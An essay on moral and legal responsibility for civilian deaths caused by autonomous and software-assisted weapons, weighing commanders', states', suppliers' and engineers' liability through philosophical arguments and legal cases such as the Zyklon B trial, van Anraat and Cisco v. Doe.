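- The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to pity. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.
- Since nobody is left, using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow's argument depends most on his claim that the commander cannot fairly be blamed, because if the commander can be, it does not matter that the programmers and the machine are excused. Sparrow grants that the commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument therefore works only if autonomy is more than unpredictability, and he admits that this must remain "somewhat mysterious". He compares the machines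 to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to take the blame themselves.

A drone that mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher has malfunctioned rather than chosen to kill drillers, so by Sparrow's own reasoning its commander is in the same position as the artillery officer. In 2007, he thought this was true of all existing autonomous weapons. But he also saw that a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision to fire. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile is relying on the software's judgement, much like the officer who saw a cropped image and a score of 0.94.

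### Child soldiers, bridges and accidents

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the case of child soldiers supports the opposite of Sparrow's conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them kill. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are plainly responsible for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. That case differs from the case of child soldiers because no adult had armed the boys and sent them to fight.

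This is a good reply when wrongful deaths are a likely result of sending the weapon. It is weaker for a weapon that goes wrong once in ten thousand attacks, because sending it may not be negligent. For such weapons, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. Every bridge has a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its usefulness and who bears the risk. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, and the builder is responsible if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, the collapse may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

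Some writers set two conditions for autonomous weapons. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. They argue that if an army meets both conditions, some civilians will still die by mistake, but nobody will deserve blame for those deaths.

Suppose an all-human force would wrongly kill 30 civilians in a campaign, and a force with autonomous drones would wrongly kill 12. The drones are an improvement, but if a second camera on each drone would have cut the number to five, the army did not reduce the risk as far as it could, and someone is to blame for the seven extra deaths. Nobody could identify which seven deaths the cameras would have prevented, so a widow who asks whether her husband's death was avoidable could be told only that the chance was seven in 12.

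The comparison has to cover the whole campaign. If drones make half as many mistakes per attack as pilots, but are so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Simpson and Müller's test would include this increase because it compares the total risk from each force, but an army that reports only its error rate per attack would hide it.

Critics might also object that the drones remove all risk from the army's own soldiers while leaving some for civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller answer that civilians have no reason to refuse a smaller risk just because others gain more. They compare the drones to a dam that might burst but would kill fewer villagers than the floods it prevents. This answer is fair if somebody has measured both risks honestly. A public inspector checks a bridge on behalf of the people who cross it, but the army that wants to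 use a weapon measures the risks itself, and the civilians at risk live in another country.

The comparison with bridges allows for deaths that are simply accidents. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly holds that machines cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. But while a well-tested drone's first attack on a drilling rig may be an accident, the next is not if headquarters heard about the first and changed neither the software nor the search area.

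### Answering for a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack the control that responsibility requires. Under its demanding test, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a valley does not control any particular strike in this sense, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have hit something else, or nothing. But the commander does control whether anyone in the valley is at risk of being hit.

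In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In another, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team head must explain why the risk was worth taking, but may deserve no blame. A commander can likewise owe an explanation for a drone's attack without having done wrong.

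On this view, two commanders who send identical drones over similar valleys are responsible for the same risk, even if one drone finds nothing and the other kills a drilling crew. They do seem equally to blame, since only luck made the outcomes different, but the commander whose drone killed the crew still has to face their families.

Himmelreich sets aside the question of what the commander knew, but a commander's ignorance can reopen part of the responsibility gap. If testers reported an error rate below 0.1 per cent from a range without drilling rigs, the commander controlled the launch but badly underestimated the risk. Someone should have asked whether the valley had rigs, but that may have been nobody's job. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. It can do so here only if, before the drone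 takes off, the army has assigned someone to ask about the rigs.

These replies defeat Sparrow's argument as it applies to the weapons armies have now, because a person decided to use them and can be asked why. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders using these systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement are a more immediate danger than machines with moral standing of their own.

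### Blaming the nearest operator

An army can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology instead of the person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that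 misled the operators.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. All 228 people aboard died. Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

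Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few hand-picked accidents cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, where the blame fell on the software and the manufacturer rather than the operators. Investigators had been working for months before the press reported the story, which suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident.

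An officer who approves a target every 29 seconds is an obvious person to blame when a strike goes wrong. Requiring a person to approve each attack can make matters worse if it gives the army someone to blame without giving that person the time or evidence to judge the attack. If the officer could have found out very little in the time available, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the procedure.

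### One strike and five states of mind

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a criminal conviction for a death requires that the accused acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, as well as having caused the death.

In a hypothetical case, a captain approves a strike on a truck that software has labelled a launcher. The truck is actually a drilling rig, and four workers die. The table shows whether the captain might be held responsible under two standards. The stricter one requires intent and knowledge, while the other also accepts recklessness.

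| What the captain thought | State of mind | Intent and knowledge required | Recklessness enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew they were drillers and wanted them dead | Intent | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wanted only to block the road with the wreck, but knew the drillers would die | Knowledge | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew the software often confused rigs with launchers and that crews worked there, but approved without looking | Recklessness | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
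| Never thought of rigs, though a careful officer would have opened the second image | Negligence | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Checked every available source, and all pointed to a launcher | No fault | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The stricter standard comes from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which applies unless another rule provides otherwise. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes its definition of intent, which requires the accused to mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The reckless captain knew only that the consequence might occur. The quoted definition is narrower than the reading of Crootof, a legal scholar, who says that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness and treats the Statute as applying the same standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept recklessness, so the captain could be convicted under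 its standard and acquitted under Article 30. The difference would matter in any trial over Minab, because the UN mission called the American conduct there reckless.

Careless reliance on software will usually fall in the fourth row, because an officer who trusts a score of 0.94 does not know that the people at the truck are civilians. An officer who reads the test report and learns about the rigs faces more legal risk than one who never opens it. The Red Cross's commentary on the Additional Protocols, which Crootof quotes, says that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment. An army can punish the officer on that basis, but the failure does not make the strike a war crime.

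A prosecutor might try to show that someone higher in the chain of command had the necessary knowledge. For example, a general might know that one nomination in ten is wrong and still order staff to approve 100 of them unchecked. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the general can be practically certain that some of the strikes will hit the wrong people. But anyone who commands a long campaign with human pilots can also be practically certain of that, and the general still means each strike to hit a military target. A court would more naturally call this recklessness, because the general knew the error rate and could have ordered checks.

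Some states, such as the Netherlands and Azerbaijan, allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. In 1921 a German court convicted an officer of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof opposes extending liability for negligence to international law. She argues that fatal mistakes are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would seem to choose their cases for political reasons. Her objection is much weaker against a lesser offence under an army's own law. American military law already punishes soldiers for deaths they cause through culpable negligence, and a similar charge would suit the captain who ignored the second image. But the army would have to prosecute its own officer for following a procedure that the army designed.

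### What a commander should have known

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop other people's crimes. Under the rule of command responsibility, a superior is liable if subordinates committed a crime and the superior had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander has "reason to know" only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A colonel who is sent a report that a platoon is shooting prisoners has to investigate, and leaving the report unread is no excuse. Without such information, the colonel has no duty to look for crimes. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about, which arguably demands more active supervision.

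This rule comes close to punishing negligence, but the main obstacle to applying it to careless use of software is that it requires a subordinate's crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who carelessly approves a wrong target does not commit one if the crime requires intent and knowledge. If twenty officers each approve a strike on civilians by mistake, and none of them is guilty, the general who gave them 29 seconds per target has not failed to prevent a crime. To convict the general, a prosecutor would have to show that the general personally acted with a guilty mind.

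Effective control is less of a problem than it looks, because a commander can ground every drone that uses a program. Most colonels can do less about a soldier who has gone rogue. The commander still cannot punish the program and may not be able to stop it once an attack begins.

It is also unclear what counts as a warning. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), in a passage that Crootof quotes, asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make. A drone's attack on a drilling rig is a warning about every drone with the same software, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence about the rest of the platoon.

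Several scholars have proposed rewriting the rule to cover weapons as well as subordinates. Geoffrey Corn, for example, would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for failures they should have foreseen when they reviewed it. Crootof objects that all such proposals make negligence a crime. Corn's version still has the advantage of applying to people who had months to think rather than to officers who had seconds.

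### Making the state pay

A state whose forces seriously violate the law of war owes full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology, even if no individual is guilty. This duty is hard to enforce. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy did not publicly punish anyone.

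Crootof wants to build on this kind of responsibility by recognising "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state must answer. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. For autonomous weapons, she would make the state strictly liable, as the law often does with owners of dangerous animals, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. A family in a war zone would find that nearly impossible to prove because they cannot inspect the software, and the state is best able to make the weapon safer.

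In the earlier example of drones that wrongly kill 12 civilians, a second camera would have saved seven of them. If the state owes $500,000 for each death under strict liability, adding the cameras saves it $3.5 million in compensation. Strict liability also discourages unnecessary missions, because the state pays for every wrongful death, whereas under a negligence rule a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing however often it flies.

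If the cameras cost $5 million, however, the state saves money by leaving them off and paying compensation for the deaths. Crootof accepts that tort law puts a price on conduct while criminal law forbids it, and she would keep criminal trials for people who act deliberately or recklessly. A separate rule would still have to require the cameras, as Simpson and Müller's condition about feasible precautions does.

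States may never agree to any of this. Countries have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. In 2016 only 72 of the United Nations' 193 members accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof thinks states might accept liability if it did not brand them as criminals. She points out that the United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But it chose whom to pay and how much, rather than letting a tribunal decide.

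Limiting strict liability to autonomous weapons would also create a loophole. An army could avoid strict liability by having an officer press a button before each attack, and that officer could then be blamed as well. The missiles that hit the school at Minab would not have been covered, because people had chosen their target. A state could also argue that an honest, reasonable mistake did not violate the law of war.

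In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) proposed a broader scheme that closes these loopholes. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. This is fairer, because a bereaved family's loss is the same whether a person or a program picked the target. It would also cost states far more, so they have even less reason to agree to it.

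Compensation does not meet every need that a trial would. Human Rights Watch argues that punishment deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. Where nobody is guilty, a trial cannot provide that satisfaction either, but relatives can still be told what happened. A tribunal that awards compensation could also require the state to explain how the truck got on the list, who approved the strike and what information they had at the time.

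## Holding designers, engineers and companies responsible

The engineer whose code ranked the drilling rig worked for one of several companies that helped build the targeting software. None of these companies chose the target or fired the missile. Courts have nevertheless found suppliers guilty of war crimes, and two of the clearest cases concern poison gas.

### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm that sold Zyklon B. The German army used the gas to kill lice, and the SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned the firm. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, ran it whenever Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician. The prosecutor charged all three with supplying the gas while knowing that the SS would use it to kill people.

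The official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, summarises the evidence. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch recorded advising army leaders to kill Jews with the gas. A stenographer said that Tesch had told her in 1942 about the gassing of human beings. There was no direct evidence against Weinbacher. The prosecutor argued that he must have read the travel reports to run the business, and that he could hardly have overlooked the orders from Auschwitz, the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so the size of the orders would not have made anyone suspicious. This serious objection makes the case against Weinbacher much weaker than the case against Tesch.

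The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members to consider whether Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. If he could not, the judge advocate said, knowing how the gas was used would not make him guilty. The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. The law report gives no reasons for the verdict, so the court may instead have acquitted Drosihn because it doubted that he knew how the gas was used.

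Sehm did know, by his own account. He copied down what he had read, took the note home and burned it the next day on a friend's advice. Nobody charged him. Weinbacher's lawyer complained that his client was only an employee too, but Weinbacher, unlike Sehm, could have turned down an order.

Tesch's lawyer argued that the gas had a legitimate purpose and that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch, but the court still convicted him. A software company might use the same two arguments today.

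### Frans van Anraat's chemicals

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the 1980s. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court later cut it by six months because the case had lasted so long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

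According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the appeal court found it enough that van Anraat knew Iraq was making mustard gas from his chemical, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas. The court did not require proof that he knew which towns Iraq would attack. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that the Supreme Court also relied on his role as Iraq's sole supplier after the attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people. But that attack came in March 1988, and the appeal court dated his last deliveries to that spring, so what he knew before Halabja is better evidence for most of the shipments.

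For help to count as a contribution to a crime, Dutch law requires only that it made the crime easier, even if the criminal could have managed without it. Van Anraat's help would have met a stricter test. The Dutch appeal court found, in a judgment quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), that he had supplied at least 38 per cent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, and that Iraq depended on him completely from 1985. Dawn reported at the time that the trial judge refused to let him argue that the attacks would have happened anyway. That argument was also weak on the facts, because other suppliers had pulled out under international pressure.

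A 1925 treaty had banned the use of poison gas in war, so anyone who knew that Iraq would use mustard gas in battle knew that this would break the law. Targeting software is more like Zyklon B because it has both lawful and criminal uses, so the supplier's guilt depends on what it knows about the particular customer.

### Knowledge or purpose

Lawyers call this kind of help aiding and abetting. The act can be practical assistance, encouragement or moral support, and international tribunals require it to have a substantial effect on the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the helper to know that the assistance would contribute to the crime, while Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

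Van Anraat would be hard to convict under the Rome Statute. The Dutch appeal court found that he had no sympathy with Iraq's aims and acted only for money. If the Statute's word "purpose" means wanting the crime to happen, he might be acquitted. Some lawyers read the word more broadly, to cover someone who knows what the customer will do and chooses to help. Under the Statute's separate rule on contributing to a group's crime, knowing the group's intention can be enough.

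Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal also disagreed about aid to an army that fights lawfully some of the time. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, who as head of the Yugoslav army had sent weapons and officers to Bosnian Serb forces. They held that he had supported the forces' general war effort and had not specifically directed his help towards their crimes. A year later another panel of appeals judges rejected the requirement of specific direction. The first ruling would give more protection to a company that sells general-purpose software to an army.

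Even under the second ruling, a prosecutor would struggle to convict such a company, because aiding a crime requires that someone else commit one. An officer who honestly mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher probably commits no war crime, so the engineer has not aided one, however careless the engineer was. The company would also need to know more than the general fact that some soldiers commit crimes in every long war, since any army supplier knows that.

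The case changes if the company learns how a particular unit uses the product. Suppose an army asks for a lower threshold because it wants to attack people it knows are civilians. If the company's staff understand this and make the change, they have adapted the tool to the crime. A company that continues its service after seeing strong evidence of such attacks also risks being held responsible, especially if the unit could not operate without that service.

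### Suing the maker in the United States

Victims can sue over carelessness that is not a crime, but American law gives military suppliers two kinds of protection.

Boyle v. United Technologies, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a training crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

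The condition about warnings rewards a company for reporting that its software confuses rigs with launchers. But it covers only dangers the company knows about, so a company that never tests its software on rigs has nothing to report. A contract can correct this by specifying which tests the company must run.

The second protection concerns combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They had sued the government over the crew's mistakes and several companies over the design of Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system. Congress has kept the government immune from claims over combat in wartime. Judge Reinhardt explained that Congress did not want to make troops cautious when boldness was needed, or to compensate a few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people. He extended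 the protection to the makers of Aegis, reasoning that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force.

Reinhardt's point about boldness is persuasive for a crew with minutes to act, but not for engineers who work in an office for years before a battle. Under his rule, the passengers also have no claim, because the crew mistook them for an enemy. A better design might have prevented that kind of error.

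The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) may weaken this protection. An American soldier sued Fluor, a contractor whose employee, a Taliban operative, had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army had found that Fluor supervised the man poorly, contrary to instructions. The court let the suit proceed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did, and a wartime setting alone does not protect a contractor.

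Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, repeated an example from Boyle. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A contract for software that finds 95 per cent of launchers, with no mention of other vehicles, looks much like that one. The drillers' families could argue that the company, not the Pentagon, decided to train the software on hardly any rigs. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* says plaintiffs have to show a gap between what the government wanted and what the contractor did.

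The company would answer that the Pentagon tested the software, accepted it and decided to fire. It would add that Hencely was an American soldier, while the drillers were the people under attack. The majority did not mention the airliner case, so it is uncertain how much of Reinhardt's rule survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could pass a law to protect contractors in combat, as it has for those working on atomic weapons tests, or deny them this protection altogether.

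### Cisco v. Doe

Foreign victims could once also use the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 against an American company that helped a foreign government. The statute lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the technology company Cisco under it in 2011. They said Cisco had designed the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture believers.

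On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the people suing Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six of the nine justices that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits interfere with foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the main violation, there can be no claim for aiding it. The court left in place the three kinds of claim familiar in 1789, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conduct. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who aid torture. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with the ruling on the 1991 act.

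According to Sotomayor's dissent, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California built tools to identify individual believers. The case never reached trial, so these allegations remain unproven. The ruling does not depend on whether they are true, so a company that deliberately builds software to help a foreign army hunt civilians would be equally safe from a new claim under the statute.

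Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, calls the statute a "toothless relic" and quotes the law professor Harold Koh, who had warned that immunity might extend to companies that build systems that autonomously commit war crimes. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, had supported the plaintiffs in court. His title overstates the ruling, which concerns who may sue and does not make it lawful to help with torture or murder. Prosecutors can still bring charges where criminal law applies, and Scheffer notes that victims may be able to sue in state and foreign courts. In 2015 a Dutch appeal court confirmed that van Anraat must compensate victims of the gas attacks, according to *Decision that Van Anraat must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*, by the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

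### Dividing blame among many hands

Van Anraat was Iraq's only supplier, but most weapons have many. Another suit over the Iranian airliner named 12 defence contractors (Tashima, *Nejad v. United States*). The difficulty of blaming any one of them is an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980.

Suppose four suppliers and employees had a part in the software that ranked the drilling rig:

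- A model developer sold a general image-recognition model, with a warning that it does badly on objects that are rare in its training data.
- A data supplier delivered 50,000 labelled pictures of trucks, as ordered. Four of them showed drilling rigs.
- An integrator, the company that assembled the system, trained the model on those pictures and designed a screen that showed officers a cropped image and a score.
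- A junior engineer at the integrator wrote the ranking code, noticed that rigs were missing and told a manager in writing. The manager released the software anyway.

Blame can be divided by contribution, but the contributions do not always add up to 100%. If the strike needed both the poor data and the cropped image, fixing either would have saved the drillers, so each company's contribution is 100%. If either flaw alone would have led to the strike, fixing only one would have changed nothing, so each company can say it made no difference, even though four people died. Game theorists get around this by imagining the flaws fixed one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the difference each repair makes. With two flaws, each company gets half the blame. This could be a fair way to split the cost of compensation, but it ignores what each company knew about the flaws.

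Dividing blame by control follows the judge advocate's advice about Drosihn. The integrator had the most control, since it chose the labels, the tests and the release date. The junior engineer knew about the danger but could not stop the release. But a rule based only on control and knowledge has a loophole, because a company can arrange its work so that nobody who knows about a problem has the power to act on it.

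Dividing blame by role partly closes that loophole, because a manager whose job includes asking about known faults cannot plead ignorance after failing to ask. The data supplier did its job if the order asked only for trucks, but not if it asked for every civilian vehicle common in the region. If nobody had the job of checking for rigs, whoever assigned the jobs is to blame.

The last option is to hold the company responsible. This works when ten employees each knew one fact that looked harmless, but the facts together revealed the danger. A company can also pay compensation that no engineer could afford. But a fine may hurt shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision, while the manager who made the decision keeps a bonus. The Hamburg court tried individuals, not the firm, and the International Criminal Court can try only individuals.

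| | By contribution | By control | By role | Company as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Some | Could decline the sale | Did its job if the warning was clear | Little to answer for |
| Integrator | Large | Most | Failed to test for this use | Answers for the release |
| Data supplier | Large | Little after delivery | Depends on the order | Depends on what its staff knew |
| Junior engineer | Some | Almost none | Reported the problem | Employer answers |

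The answers differ most for the data supplier and the junior engineer. Both helped to cause the deaths, but it would be unjust to punish the engineer for a release they opposed and could not prevent. The four approaches suit different purposes. Punishment should require both knowledge and control, as in Hamburg, and here it would fall on the manager if anyone. The companies can pay compensation without proof that any individual was wicked. The approach based on roles is most useful before the strike, when somebody can still be given the job of asking about rigs.

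If the junior engineer had said nothing, they would share the blame even without any power over the release, because they could have told the manager and that might have worked. Few people could fairly demand as much of Sehm, who lived under a dictatorship.

### What builders should do before a strike

A duty to disclose known limits is a light burden and does the most good early on. The warning has to be specific. "Performance may vary in new environments" protects the company but does not help an officer. A commander who reads "In our tests, the software labelled 30 per cent of truck-mounted drilling rigs as launchers" knows not to use it where people drill for water. The warning also has to reach the people who approve strikes. Palantir's denial over Minab did not settle this point.

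Companies should also build in the logs that an inquiry like the one into Minab needs. If the logs are secret, the army can hold them, provided that the company cannot alter them and the army cannot delete them unnoticed. Without such logs, the company and the army can each blame the other for the drilling rig.

Monitoring use is harder, and it would be unfair to blame a company for misuse it could not detect on a classified network. Before the sale, the company can still insist that the army report serious errors and let a few company staff with security clearance examine them. If the reports show that drones are attacking rigs, the company has to warn every customer with the same software. The Dutch appeal court said that people who trade in weapons or their raw materials need "increased vigilance", which at least means not ignoring such reports.

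Professional codes give individual engineers similar duties. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States puts the safety of the public first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. On a secret programme, that authority might be an inspector general or a congressional committee, since telling a newspaper could be a crime. The code does not specify whether "the public" includes civilians in an enemy country, who are most at risk from targeting software. Many software engineers belong to no professional body and need no licence, so they can break such a code without losing the right to work.

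Refusing is the last resort. An engineer who has reported the missing rigs and sees the manager release the software anyway can decline to work on the next version. Someone else may take over, but the objection is then on record, and the replacement cannot claim that nobody knew. A company should stop supplying a customer once it has good evidence that the customer is using the product for crimes. Tesch and van Anraat both had such evidence and kept supplying their customers.

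### Would liability drive careful firms away?

The three dissenters in the Hencely case feared that lawsuits would make it harder for the government to use contractors in combat, according to the Congressional Research Service. A similar worry about software is that lawsuits would drive out careful companies and leave the business to those that care less about being sued.

Liability gives companies less reason to be careful if they can't pay the claims against them. Suppose a careful company spends $5 million a year on extra tests, and faults in its software cause one wrongful death a year. A careless company skips the tests, and its faults cause five. Without liability, the careless company spends $5 million less. If each death costs the maker $2 million, the careful company pays $7 million in all and the careless one pays $10 million. But if the careless company has only $1 million and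 goes bankrupt after the first claim, it pays $6 million less than the careful one. Lawyers would also prefer to sue the company that has money.

A government can prevent this by buying only from companies with enough insurance. An insurer that has to pay for wrongful deaths would want to see the test results, and would charge more for software that nobody had tested on rigs. The premiums would raise the price of the software, but the government would then pay for the risk instead of leaving the victims to bear it.

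Liability for every wrongful death could still deter a company that had tested thoroughly and warned the army, because the army might ignore the warning. A narrower rule would hold a company liable only if it hid a known fault, skipped tests that a competent maker would have run, or broke the military's instructions. The integrator would be liable under this rule because its manager had the engineer's written warning and released the software without telling the army.

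The dissenters also warned that trials could expose secrets and take soldiers away from their duties. These are real risks, and a closed tribunal with judges who have security clearance could reduce them. To decide whether the integrator hid the fault, the tribunal would need the engineer's warning, the test results and the contract, but not the commander's reasons for ordering the strike.
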